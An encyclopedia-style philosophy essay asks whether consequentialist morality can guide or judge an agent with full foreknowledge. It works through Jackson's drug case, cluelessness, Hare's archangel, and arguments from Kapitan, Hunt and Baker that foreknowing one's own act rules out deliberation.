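# Can an agent with full foreknowledge be judged by consequentialist morality?

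## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how its consequences compare with those of the other acts open to the agent. Human agents seldom know these consequences in advance, so consequentialists have developed probability estimates, averages, rules of thumb and excuses for honest error. An agent who knew everything that was going to happen would have little use for most of these. This raises the question of whether such an agent would have any use for consequentialist morality itself, or whether the theory even applies to it. God is the usual example, and most of the relevant work is in ethics, action theory and the philosophy of religion.

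### Two doctors

Frank Jackson published the standard case about ignorance and moral theory in 1991, though *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) points to an earlier version by Donald Regan. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a bothersome but not dangerous skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot find out which is which. We can add a second doctor who has the same patient and the same three drugs but knows that B is the cure. Unlike Jill, this doctor can choose the cure without guessing.

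Suppose relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and John's death −1000, and that, given Jill's evidence, B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Average for Jill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Consequentialism has two versions, which give different answers about what Jill ought to do. Savulescu and Wilkinson (2019), in *Consequentialism and the Law in Medicine*, state the basic idea that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, quotes a fuller formula from Julia Driver that explicitly compares the act with the agent's alternatives. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have a better outcome, whatever the agent believed.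 On this view, if B is the cure, then B is the right drug for Jill to give, and A is wrong. Jill knows that A is wrong in this sense, because one of the other two drugs is certain to do better.

Expected-value consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher average value, weighted by the probabilities on the agent's evidence. The average for B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000), or −450, and the average for C is the same. A gets 80 whatever happens, so Jill should give A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* has less extreme values (90, 100 and −100) but the same ranking. With the values in the table, Jill would have to be a little over 98 per cent sure that B was the cure before its average exceeded A's. At 95 per cent, B is very likely to be the best drug, but its average is only 45. Jackson's point was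 that an agent short of knowledge should not just pick whatever is most likely to turn out best.

According to Mason, Fred Feldman disputes this verdict, insisting in a case with the same structure that the right act is the one that would actually be best. This dispute doesn't arise for the second doctor. She gives probability 1 to B being the cure, so the average value of each drug is its actual value (80 for A, 100 for B and −1000 for C), and both forms of consequentialism pick B.

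In 1971 R. Eugene Bales drew a separate distinction, between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to choose, while a decision procedure is a method an agent uses to choose what to do. "Give the drug that will cure him" may be a good criterion for Jill's case, but she cannot use it to choose a drug. The expected-value formula can serve as both criterion and procedure, at least in cases this simple. Jackson thought that an ethical theory had to supply a procedure as well as a criterion, because a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". Mason doubts that this favours the expected-value view as much as Jackson supposed, since ordinary people often cannot work out expected values either.

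### Knowing everything, and knowing the future

Omniscience is knowledge of every true proposition. Some philosophers add that an omniscient being believes nothing false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* treats this addition as unnecessary, because someone who knows every truth also knows which propositions are false and presumably cannot believe them. Philosophers still disagree about which truths there are to know. Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known apart from present trends and tendencies, and Richard Swinburne does not require an omniscient being to know future free actions. Boethius held that God is outside time and sees all events at once, so strictly speaking God knows nothing ahead of time. Whether omniscience includes knowing what would have followed from options nobody took also depends on whether there are such truths.

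Full foreknowledge is knowledge of everything that will happen, including the agent's own future acts. It comes close to what philosophers of religion call simple foreknowledge, which Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, describes as complete, exact and certain knowledge of the actual future, with no implication that God has predetermined it. Hasker is an open theist and denies that God has such knowledge of free human acts. On his view, God can be omniscient without having full foreknowledge, so an argument about full foreknowledge does not apply to God. An agent might also foresee the whole future but not be omniscient, because it is ignorant of much of the past. The argument therefore depends on full foreknowledge, and omniscience matters only insofar as it includes full foreknowledge.

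The certainty in Hasker's description also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) gives an example of everyday foreknowledge in which an academic believes on strong evidence that term will begin on a certain date, and it does. We would normally say she knew, although events could have proved her wrong. An agent with only this kind of foreknowledge would still have some reason to hedge, because even a small chance of killing John counts for a lot when his death is worth −1000. The argument assumes full foreknowledge, which leaves no such chance.

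Both properties differ from conditional knowledge, which is knowledge of what would follow from each option if the agent took it. Full foreknowledge covers only the future that will happen, while conditional knowledge also covers the outcomes of acts that nobody will ever perform.

The second doctor, as described so far, knows what would happen if she prescribed each of the three drugs, but not which one she will prescribe. The agent in the argument also knows its own choice, as though the doctor had known since medical school that she would write "B" on the prescription this morning.

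### The argument

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. Consequentialist morality is for agents who must choose under uncertainty.
2. An agent with full foreknowledge has no uncertainty, and it already knows what it will do.
3. Such an agent needs no reasons in order to settle what it does.
4. So consequentialist morality has no point for such an agent, or does not apply to it.

No single author seems to have defended the whole of this argument. It combines premises from several philosophers, or premises similar to theirs. It draws on Jackson for the need for guidance, and on Tomis Kapitan, Isaac Levi, Jay Wallace, Jan Österberg and Derek Baker for the conflict between foreknowing an act and deciding on it. It also draws on Mark Murphy's account of divine reasons, in which the good of creatures can justify God in acting without requiring God to act.

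Premise 1 is stronger than anything Jackson claims. He holds that a moral theory must be able to guide people who lack knowledge. The argument requires that guiding them be the theory's only purpose, but people clearly use moral theories in other ways too. In Mason's example, Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, and she may well remark that B would have been the right one. She isn't asking for guidance, because the choice is over. If her remark is appropriate, removing uncertainty takes away consequentialism's use as a guide but not its use in judging choices.

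The second half of premise 2, that the agent already knows its own act, is a problem only if knowing what one will do is incompatible with making up one's mind about it, as many philosophers think it is. In *Omniprescient Agency*, Hunt states the principle that one cannot deliberate over what one already knows is going to happen, where deliberation is weighing considerations in order to settle what to do. He observes that many have found the principle, suitably qualified, about as secure as philosophical truths get. It hardly limits human beings, who know little of the future and would not deliberate about things like sunrise anyway. But it threatens to rule out deliberation entirely for an all-knowing agent. Hunt's later paper *Two Problems with Knowing the Future* (1997) describes a broader worry, that holding a belief about how some part of the future will turn out puts that part beyond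 one's own agency. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker offers a proof that no perfectly rational omniscient agent is possible.

Premise 3 is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent does not have to reason its way to a choice. Aquinas similarly held that God's knowledge does not proceed from premises to conclusions. The second doctor also chooses without such reasoning when she sees B on the shelf and reaches for it, but she still has a reason to give B, which is that it will cure John. The premise may also mean that nothing counts for or against what the agent does, or at least that nothing could make it a fault to act otherwise. Neither quick choosing nor perfect knowledge supports this much larger claim. Murphy's account is relevant to it, but he bases that account on the kind of reasons God has, not on how much God knows.

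### The nearest text

The text closest to the whole argument is a short paper in Swedish, Österberg (2005), *Konsekventialism och handlingsvägledning* ("Consequentialism and Action Guidance"). It starts from an old objection, which G. E. Moore thought the most serious of all, that we know too little about the consequences of our acts to use consequentialism to find out what to do. Some consequentialists reply that the fault is ours, since an agent who knew everything morally relevant could use the theory without difficulty, but Österberg denies that even this agent could.

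Suppose an agent must choose now between x and y. Österberg argues that which of them is right depends on how the world will go afterwards, and so in part on what the agent will do in later situations. To know which is right, the agent must therefore know what it will do in all of those situations. But someone who already knows what they will do in a situation can neither deliberate nor decide when they get there, and a being that can do neither is not a genuine agent. Complete knowledge, in Österberg's phrase, destroys agency. The theory could guide such an agent at most once, when it acquired its knowledge.

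An obvious objection is that, to decide well now, the agent has to know about its later acts but not about its present one. Österberg agrees, but argues that the agent will know its present act anyway. It has long known its later acts, which determine which present act is best, and it knows that it is a consequentialist who will do what is best, so it can infer what it will do now.

This depends on actualism, the disputed view that what an agent ought to do now depends on what it would in fact do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, writers on the subject commonly assume that there are facts about how an agent would act in any given situation, not merely about how it might act. Baker notes that Österberg concluded in an earlier paper, from 1998, that actualism cannot be combined with a morality that guides action. A consequentialist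 who rejected actualism could therefore reject this argument, though perhaps not other arguments for the same conclusion.

Österberg's paper also lacks premise 3, and counts against it. His ideal agent is a convinced consequentialist that can predict its own conduct because it will do whatever there is most reason to do. He is criticising consequentialism, which he thinks has a serious problem if it can guide neither us nor anyone better informed. He does not claim that the agent's acts are beyond judgement.

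### Three conclusions

Line 4 ("has no point for such an agent, or does not apply to it") covers three conclusions of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that the agent needs no guidance. The second doctor faces no risks, so she does not need a formula for weighing them. One can grant this and still hold that she was right to give B, so a defender of objective consequentialism would not consider it an objection.

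A stronger conclusion is that guidance is impossible, rather than superfluous. If the doctor has known for twenty years that she will prescribe B, then on Hunt's principle the rule "give the drug with the best outcome" could never help her decide. Österberg's argument, if it works, establishes this stronger conclusion.

The strongest claim is that the agent's acts are neither right nor wrong by any consequentialist standard. This does not follow from the lack of guidance alone. An act can meet a criterion of rightness even if nobody used that criterion to choose it, so the argument needs a further premise to show that we cannot judge the agent by a standard the agent cannot use. Such a premise could be drawn from Österberg, who argues that in everyday morality "right" and "wrong" are tied to guilt, blame and responsibility, and that these ties hold only if the standard can guide the people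 it applies to. Without those ties, doing wrong is no more troubling than backing the wrong horse in a race. A consequentialist might answer that our ordinary concepts are defective and ought to be replaced, as Bentham seems to have thought, but Österberg finds no good argument for replacing them in Bentham or in anyone since.

However, his case for the tie does not easily carry over to an agent who knows everything. He points out that we cannot blame someone for a wrong act if she had no way of discovering what made it wrong. That is a good excuse for Jill, but not for a doctor who knows what each drug would do. If this doctor's acts do escape assessment, it must be because she could not deliberate. Suppose she gives John drug C. She knew that it would kill him and that B would have cured him, and she had also known for years that she would give him C. Anyone who draws the strongest conclusion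 has to explain why her foreknowledge of her own act should stop us from calling it wrong.

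## What consequentialism does for agents who lack knowledge, and what is left when they have it

According to premise 1, consequentialist morality is for agents who must choose under uncertainty. This is true of much of what consequentialists have added to the basic idea that an act is right if its outcome is best. Several of the best-known objections to that idea also depend on human ignorance. An agent who knew every outcome would not need most of the additions, and those objections would not apply to it.

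### Estimates, rules and excuses

Jill's case shows how expected values lose their use as knowledge improves. Suppose a laboratory can run a test that names either B or C as the cure. The test has accuracy q, meaning that it names the right drug with probability q, whichever drug that is. B and C were equally likely beforehand, so Jill should now have confidence q in the drug that the test names. Giving that drug brings a cure with probability q and death with probability 1 − q, so its average value is

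100q − 1000(1 − q) = 1100q − 1000.

Drug A still gets 80, so following the test is better only when 1100q − 1000 is more than 80, that is, when q is more than 1080/1100, or about 0.982.

| Accuracy of the test (q) | Average if Jill follows it | Drug with the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −450 | A |
| 0.9 | −10 | A |
| 0.98 | 78 | A |
| 0.99 | 89 | The one the test names |
| 1 | 100 | The one the test names |

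A test that is right 98 times out of 100 should make no difference to what Jill prescribes. Even a perfect test improves her position by only 20, the gap between relief and a cure, because she could already avoid killing John by giving him A. The threshold also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. With the Stanford Encyclopedia's milder values it would be 0.95, and if John's death counted as −100,000 it would be about 0.9998. Making his death even worse would move the threshold closer to 1, but it would never reach 1. At q = 1 the badness of his death is multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the average.

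This is also the only point at which expected-value and objective consequentialism are sure to agree. If the test is 99% accurate, the drug it indicates is the right one on the expected-value view. But one time in a hundred that drug will kill John, which makes it the wrong one on the objective view.

Consequentialists may have reasons other than ignorance to use averages. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, notes that if some future events have a real chance of between 0 and 1, an objective consequentialist might rank acts by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by those chances. Even an agent who knew everything about the present would then need such averages. An agent with full foreknowledge would not need them for the act it is going to perform, because it knows how that act will turn out, but it might still need them for its other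 options.

Lack of information is only one reason to use rules of thumb. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, lists bias, prejudice and lack of time among the problems that lead some utilitarians to recommend simple secondary principles for everyday use. An agent who already knows the outcomes needs no time to work them out, but she can still be biased. If the second doctor knows that drug C will kill John and that she will inherit his house, a fixed habit of never harming patients may improve her conduct more than any further information could.

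Excuses for honest error matter most to objective consequentialists, because they have to count some well-meant acts as wrong. Suppose the 99 per cent test indicates drug C, Jill trusts the result and gives John the drug, and he dies. On the objective view she acted wrongly, but hardly anyone would blame her. An agent who knew what C would do could not plead honest error, although it could still plead that somebody had forced it to act.

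### The long run

The table of drug values stops at John's cure, relief or death, but real consequences continue after that. This led James Lenman to argue, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), that consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument from three premises: we have no idea what the long-term effects of any of our acts will be; if consequentialism is true, these effects determine what we ought to do; and an adequate ethical theory must guide action, so it cannot give us reasons that lie beyond our knowledge.

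In an example adapted from Lenman, a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Less dramatic acts can have equally large effects. Someone who drives to work delays other drivers by a few seconds, which eventually changes when some couple conceives. The couple has a different child, who affects the timing of other conceptions, and so on. The second doctor knows that B will cure John, but, like Jill, she has no idea what his descendants will do. If one of them starts a war, B may turn out to be the wrong drug.

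Some consequentialists have hoped that distant effects would fade away. Silva's *Debunking Objective Consequentialism* quotes Moore and J. J. C. Smart to this effect; Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. If the example about driving is right, the effects grow instead. Shelly Kagan's reply works even if they grow. An act has a very small chance of leading to some unforeseen disaster and a corresponding chance of leading to something wonderful. If we have no reason to expect either, the two cancel out when we decide what to do.

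Chappell defends a similar reply, using Lenman's own distinction between visible consequences, which we can know about, and invisible ones, which we cannot. On this view, the invisible ones count neither for nor against any option, so saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, however long the future is. Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, the disputed idea that we should treat every possibility as equally probable by default. Hilary Greaves answered that a restricted version of the principle can be relied on in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness. For example, we have no grounds for thinking that saving an arbitrary person is more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years from now than to prevent one.

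Greaves also describes complex cluelessness, in which we have reasons to think one option is systematically better for the long run, other reasons to think it is worse, and no clear way to weigh them. If fewer children die of malaria, for example, the population may be permanently larger, which could be good or bad. Assuming even odds seems arbitrary here. Chappell replies that the sceptic still has to show how we should revise the initial estimate of one life saved. This reply seems weaker than Greaves's point about simple cases, because someone who is sure there will be a large effect, but unsure of its direction, has a reason to distrust an estimate that leaves it out.

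Lenman also argued that the reason to save one life would be negligible next to such enormous invisible stakes. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on how much good saving the life does, not on how large the other stakes are. The more radical reply rejects the premise about guidance. Suppose you must pull a magic lever to the left or right, and you know only that the fate of the world depends on which you choose. Morality cannot help you choose, but it would be strange to infer that the fate of the world does not matter. You lack information, and a different moral theory would not supply it.

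An agent with full foreknowledge would know where the lever was going to end up and what would follow. To know which way to pull it, the agent would also have to know what would happen if it pulled the other way, and Hajek doubts that there are always truths of this kind. If there are, and the agent knows them, none of the consequences would be invisible to it, so Lenman's first premise would be false for that agent and it would need no principle of indifference.

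Even with full foreknowledge, the agent in the malaria case might not know whether a larger population is better. It would know how many people were going to live and how their lives would go, but the question is partly about value, and knowledge of the future does not answer it. An omniscient agent would know the answer if the question has a correct one.

### What an agent is able to do

Howard-Snyder argues that our ignorance leaves us unable to produce the best consequences available to us, and that since "ought" implies "can", it is not true that we ought to produce them. This sounds contradictory, because available acts are by definition ones we can perform. She compares the situation to playing chess against the champion Anatoly Karpov. Some series of moves would defeat him, and she is free to make those moves, yet she cannot beat him.

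Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?*, traces this inability to the player's ignorance. She can push a pawn and continue with the winning moves, but she doesn't know that those moves would beat Karpov. Similarly, Jill can hand John drug B, which would cure him, but she doesn't know that it would. On Howard-Snyder's account of ability, an agent can do something only if trying to do it would make success very likely. If Jill tries to cure John by picking B or C, she has an even chance of success, so in this sense she cannot cure him.

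Erik Carlson replied with the case of a locked safe. You do not know its ten-digit combination, but you can dial any ten digits, including the right ones. Carlson concluded that there is a good sense in which you can open the safe. Andrić thinks this gives people too many abilities. By the same reasoning, you could write an article explaining how to cure AIDS (an example from Eric Wiland), since you can type each of the words. Ordinary morality does not require you to write that article, though it surely would if you could.

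Andrić defends objective consequentialism differently, arguing that its general formula explains what makes acts obligatory but does not impose a duty of its own. The chess player has a duty to make certain moves, which she can do, but no further duty "to produce the best consequences", which she cannot do. Howard-Snyder had objected that without this further duty the theory becomes a huge list of unrelated instructions, such as playing these moves or checking that email. Andrić thinks the list is not incoherent, because the formula explains why each item is on it. This is close to Bales's separation of criteria from procedures. Andrić nevertheless thinks that objective consequentialism fails, because agents so often do not know which act they ought to perform.

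This dispute does not matter once the agent has the missing knowledge. The second doctor can cure John even on Howard-Snyder's demanding account, because if she tries to, she will give him B and he will recover. A player who knew how Karpov would answer every possible move could beat him whenever a winning line existed. Knowledge does not remove other kinds of inability, but these are not a problem for the theory. If the pharmacy has run out of B, curing John is not one of the doctor's options, and the best available act is to give him A.

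### Luck and responsibility

Silva's own objection is that if objective consequentialism is true, we don't know that it would be wrong to murder a large part of a population, though most people would say they do know this. The argument begins with a lottery ticket at very long odds. The draw has taken place, but the holder has not heard the result. She believes that her ticket has lost, and it has, but most philosophers would deny that she knows it. A common explanation is that knowledge must be safe, which means that the person could not easily have had a false belief on the matter by the same method. Her belief is not safe, because a few numbered balls could easily have fallen differently and made her ticket win.

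Silva compares the long-run effects of an act to a lottery in which a chain of people choose the winning digits one by one, each influenced by the choice before. The 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, was very unlikely to have the best consequences in the long run. But it could easily have helped bring about a change in gun laws that prevented many later shootings, or altered who was born so that some future dictator never existed. If consequentialism is true, our belief that the shooting was wrong is like the belief that a lottery ticket has lost, which is very probably true but could easily be false.

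The argument implies that consequentialists cannot support their theory by showing that it explains such convictions, because if the theory is true, we are not justified in holding them. Silva allows a partial exception for theories that count only people who already exist or who would exist whatever we did, because history can show how past acts affected them. A critic might also deny that knowledge has to be safe, or doubt that a reversal over several centuries could "easily" have happened.

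An agent with full foreknowledge knows what will happen and does not have to infer it from what is probable. If the El Paso shooting had led to reforms that saved thousands of lives, most people would still have believed it was wrong, on the same grounds as before. This agent would have foreseen the reforms and drawn a different conclusion. Whether an act is right would still depend on events decades later that could easily have gone differently. But the agent's belief would have changed with those events, so it would not be true by luck.

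Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, proposes a more general restriction, the Responsibility Constraint, which requires an account of right action to be such that "an agent could reasonably be deemed responsible for acting rightly or wrongly". Suppose you look through a telescope and see someone drowning in a pond a few miles away. It would be better if the person lived, but no sensible theory makes it wrong not to teleport there. The constraint may also exclude objective consequentialism, because people are not responsible for consequences they do not know about or cannot control. Alastair Norcross similarly advises concentrating on what is within one's control instead of being overwhelmed by what is not.

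An all-knowing agent knows about every consequence, so ignorance no longer limits what it is responsible for. The distant effects that should perhaps not count against Jill can count against it. This makes objective consequentialism easier to apply to such an agent than to us, but the argument depends on the opposite. The agent must still have control over an effect to be responsible for it. If the wind blows someone into the path of a runaway trolley, she is not responsible for stopping it, even if she had foreseen the accident for years.

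Some disputes about responsibility do not depend on ignorance. In Bernard Williams's example, which Mason discusses, Pedro offers Jim a choice between killing one of twenty people himself and letting Pedro kill them all. Jim knows what will happen either way. Williams denied that Jim would be responsible, in the sense that matters, for the deaths Pedro caused, and many consequentialists disagree. Complete knowledge of the future would not settle this dispute, so someone who sides with Williams will raise the same objection to a consequentialist judgement of an omniscient agent. But the objection is that consequentialism is false, not that it cannot be applied to such an agent.

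### What "ought" depends on

The disagreement between the two forms of consequentialism has a counterpart in a wider debate about the word "ought". Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, calls the two sides objectivists and perspectivists. Objectivists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, while perspectivists hold that it depends on the agent's limited view of them. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* explains that perspectivism has several versions, because the agent's perspective might consist of her evidence, her justified beliefs, what she knows or what she is in a position to know.

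McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, illustrate the debate with a case from Kiesewetter. A patient will die without treatment. All of the doctor's evidence indicates that one drug will cure the patient and another will kill her, but in fact the first will kill her and the second will cure her. Objectivists think the doctor ought to give the drug that will in fact cure the patient, while perspectivists think the doctor ought to give the one the evidence favours. This doctor is worse off than Jill, who knows that she does not know which drug is the cure.

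Kiesewetter defends perspectivism and argues that objectivism fails to account for how norms guide us. He admits that perspectivists have to explain advice. If a colleague who has seen a later laboratory report tells the doctor "you ought to give the other drug", the colleague seems to be correcting the doctor, although nothing was wrong with the doctor's plan given the evidence she had until then.

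When the agent knows all the relevant facts, objectivists and perspectivists agree about what it ought to do. On any version of perspectivism, its perspective contains every fact an objectivist would appeal to, and nobody could give it better advice. But an objectivist will say that the second doctor ought to give B because B is the cure, while a perspectivist will say that she ought to give it because she knows that B is the cure. They would also disagree about what she ought to do if she forgot that B is the cure.

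*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* argues against objectivism, but its argument would not count against perspectivism, and on that view too the fully informed doctor ought to give B. The argument starts from the premise that correct guidance requires an agent to believe things for the right reasons. Objectivists about action are also committed to objectivism about belief, which is supposed to imply that agents cannot believe things for the right reasons. It would follow that, if objectivism is true, no normative theory can ever correctly guide anyone, presumably including an agent who knows everything.

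### Archangels and proles

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare developed the contrast between agents who know and agents who do not into a general account of moral thinking with two levels. At the intuitive level, people rely on general principles such as "Do not kill" and "Keep your promises", which they learn mostly through their upbringing. Munzer explains that these principles have to be simple, so that people can learn them easily and cannot easily bend them to suit themselves. When simple principles conflict, people must move to the critical level, where they look closely at the facts and give equal weight to the equal preferences of everyone affected. They also use critical thinking to decide which principles to adopt at the intuitive level.

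Hare illustrates the levels with two imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The prole has those weaknesses to an extreme degree and cannot think critically at all, so he must take his principles from other people. Real people are somewhere in between. The archangel does not need ready-made principles, because it can survey the consequences of every option and reason directly from them about what to do. It resembles the ideal observer, a fully informed and impartial spectator whose reactions some philosophers use to define right and wrong, but the archangel has to act as well as judge.

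Hare's archangel is a serious difficulty for premise 1, because it has no uncertainty about outcomes and yet applies consequentialism more directly and completely than anybody else. Thomas Nagel makes the same point in his review in the *London Review of Books*, where he says that only an omniscient being with a lightning-fast mind and no emotional weaknesses could use the full utilitarian method for every act. The rest of us follow rules as an approximation. If Hare is right, consequentialism still applies to an agent with full knowledge, who doesn't need rules to approximate it.

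Hare also claimed that the logic of moral words alone leads critical thinking to utilitarianism, but neither reviewer accepts this. Nagel thinks Hare relies on an unacknowledged moral intuition, that nobody should prefer their own lesser good to the greater good of another. Nagel also doubts that our repugnance at betraying a friend is just a product of useful training. If loyalty has an independent source, then an archangel who knew that a betrayal would have slightly better consequences might still have good reason not to commit it. Two archangels could then agree on all the facts but disagree about what to do. This would be a problem for consequentialists, but it would not help the argument, because an archangel's reason for rejecting consequentialism would be that it is mistaken, not that the archangel knows everything.

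The archangel differs in one way from the agent in the argument. Hare supposes that it knows what each option would bring, but not that it has always known which option it will take. It still has to choose, and it does so by reasoning. The example therefore counts against premise 1, which is about uncertainty, but does not settle whether an agent could reason its way to an act it already foresaw.

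Hare used the two levels to answer familiar counterexamples in which killing or torturing an innocent person is certain to have the best result. Nagel agrees with him that an overwhelming revulsion against torture is better than a readiness to consider it case by case. This revulsion would stop someone with perfect knowledge from doing the best thing in a bizarre situation. They don't count this against utilitarianism, because such situations rarely or never occur.

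The blogger stanrock makes a related point in *“Omniscient Prole” Dilemmas*, using Hare's terms. In one well-known dilemma, you can save a group of people from a train by pushing a fat man in front of it, and you know for certain that this will derail the train, that the train is empty and that nobody else will be hurt. The dilemma gives an ordinary person an archangel's certainty. On this view, people hesitate because experience has taught them to distrust such predictions, and their hesitation does not show that morality contains rules independent of consequences. The post recommends either refusing to answer or putting the uncertainty back in.

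This is a plausible account of why people hesitate, though it is only a suggestion on a personal blog, and a critic could reply that pushing the man would still seem wrong to someone who really was certain. Neither of the recommended responses is possible when the agent actually has full knowledge, because then the certainty is not an artificial feature of the example. Hare and stanrock still give us some reason to be cautious about our own reactions. People have acquired their moral feelings among agents who are often wrong about the future, so the feeling that acting on consequences alone would be monstrous is weaker evidence when the agent cannot be wrong.

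The argument's mildest conclusion, that an agent with full knowledge needs no guidance, is therefore correct about estimating outcomes. But the calculation in Jill's case used values as well as probabilities. Without the probabilities, the drugs' values of 80, 100 and −1000 still rank the doctor's choices.

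## Whether an agent can decide what it already knows it will do

The second doctor can rank the drugs, but the agent in the argument also foresees its own acts. If the doctor, too, had always known that she would give John drug B this morning, perhaps she could not decide to give it to him, and consequentialism could not guide her.

### The governor and the groom

Richard Taylor illustrated the difficulty in 1964 with two examples, which Pendergraft discusses in *Against deliberation restrictions* (2014). In the first, a governor says, "I am, as a result of my forthcoming deliberations, going to reprieve Smith." The remark is odd because, if he already knows that he will reprieve Smith, his deliberations look like a sham. In the second, a groom sees the preparations for his wedding. He cannot deliberate about whether to marry while taking them as reliable signs that he is about to.

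Baker quotes Isaac Levi's slogan for this, "Deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi and Wolfgang Spohn thought that someone who is deliberating cannot even assign probabilities to her own options. We can usually measure how likely a person thinks an event is by the odds at which she will bet on it. But if we offer the doctor a bet that pays £10 if she prescribes B, whether she takes it will depend mainly on what she thinks of B, because she can win by prescribing it. Levi and Spohn added that such probabilities would not help her choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz examines both arguments critically in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). An agent with full foreknowledge is certain of what it will do, so the argument that it cannot deliberate needs only the weaker claim that certainty rules out deliberation.

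Taylor also held that people who deliberate must suppose that nothing has yet determined their choice, which would make it inconsistent for a determinist to deliberate about anything. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, looks for an account that avoids this result. He imagines a hiker at a fork in the path who believes he can take whichever branch he chooses. The hiker cannot yet tell which he will take, and he is not aware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them. A determinist could honestly say the same, because she can believe that something determines her choice without knowing what it is or which option it will make her choose. On Kapitan's view, an option is open to someone who is deliberating as long as nothing she believes implies that she will take it or that she won't.

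This lets determinists deliberate, but only if they don't know what they will do. An agent with full foreknowledge believes either that it will perform a given act or that it won't, so none of its options would be open.

### Kapitan's argument about God

It may not matter much if God cannot deliberate. Descartes was content to deny deliberation to an agent who always saw clearly what was true and good. Kapitan therefore directed his argument at intention, which is harder to give up. Hunt's reconstruction of the argument starts from the premises that God is ignorant of nothing and that God is an agent. To be an agent is to acquire, at some time, an intention to do something. Acquiring that intention requires regarding the act as an open option, and regarding it as open requires being ignorant of whether one will do it. So God is ignorant of something, which contradicts the first premise.

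Hunt rejects the claim that intentions have to be acquired. When he takes an umbrella on his way out, the act is intentional because it is connected with his beliefs and aims, such as his belief that it is raining and his wish to stay dry. If he took it because of a hypnotist's suggestion, he would have acquired the tendency to take it, but the act would not be intentional, so acquisition does not make the difference. William Alston showed how there could be an intention that nobody ever formed. In some physical systems, the value of one quantity depends on the values of others at the same moment. God's intentions might similarly depend on God's knowledge and aims, without God ever having had the knowledge before the intentions.

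Kapitan replied that to intend something is to settle one's mind, which must have been unsettled before. In *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (1996), Hunt answers that this is true of deciding but not of intending. He gives the example of having decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening. He still intends to phone her, but he is no longer settling anything. Kapitan also argued that although a general intention to help the needy might be innate, an intention to help a particular person requires information about that person, which the agent has to acquire. Hunt thinks this confuses acquiring something with having it because of something else. Gold is malleable because of its atomic structure, but it never had that structure without being malleable.

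Hunt seems to be right about an agent that has always had its intentions. This does not help an agent that learns from an oracle what it will do before it intends to do it. For such an agent, the important question is whether openness requires ignorance.

Hunt denies this too, citing Alvin Goldman's story of a man who finds a book of predictions about his life. The predictions keep coming true, so he comes to trust the book completely, and then he reads that he will kill himself in five years. He believes it, but his life is going well and he has no intention of doing so. He forms the intention only later, when his circumstances become much worse. If the story is coherent, a person can foresee an intention before having it, and can then form it without losing the foreknowledge.

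Hunt also asks why an act should have to be open relative to everything the agent believes. Nobody can change the past, so if the doctor knew that past events implied that she would give B, she might reasonably regard giving B as unavoidable. But her belief that she will give B is about the future. If she will give B, it follows that she won't give C, but not that she can't. If she concluded that she couldn't give C, she would be reasoning like the fatalists during the bombing of London in 1940, who said that precautions were useless to anyone who was going to be killed and superfluous for everyone else.

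Kapitan replied that God's past includes God's own foreknowledge. If God knew long ago that he would do something, this is already a truth about the past, and it implies that he will do it. Hunt considers this the best version of the argument, once it is restated in terms of what God believed. But some truths that seem to be about the past still depend on the future. "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994" is true whatever happens next, whereas "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994 for the last time" depends on what the speaker drinks later. Philosophers call the first a hard fact and the second a soft fact. Kapitan's argument needs God's past beliefs about the future to be hard facts, but followers of William of Ockham hold that they are soft. This dispute is central to the debate over theological fatalism, the view that God's foreknowledge leaves no room for free action.

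### From knowledge to certainty

Baker's target is not God but a theory of reasons for action that Michael Smith defends. According to this theory, what you have most reason to do is whatever you would do, or advise yourself to do, if you were perfectly rational and omniscient. Baker argues that nobody could be both, using three premises:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
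2. For any perfectly rational agent, there is some possible act that she can deliberate about.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will perform it.

Baker soon has to revise premise 1, because people usually learn what they are going to do by deciding to do it. A doctor who has compared the drugs and settled on B knows that she will give B, but this knowledge did not obstruct her deliberation, because it came from deliberating. The problem arises with non-deliberative knowledge, which comes from another source, such as a brain scan or an oracle. Baker therefore restricts premise 1 to such knowledge and strengthens premise 3 to match, since an omniscient agent would have non-deliberative grounds for all its beliefs.

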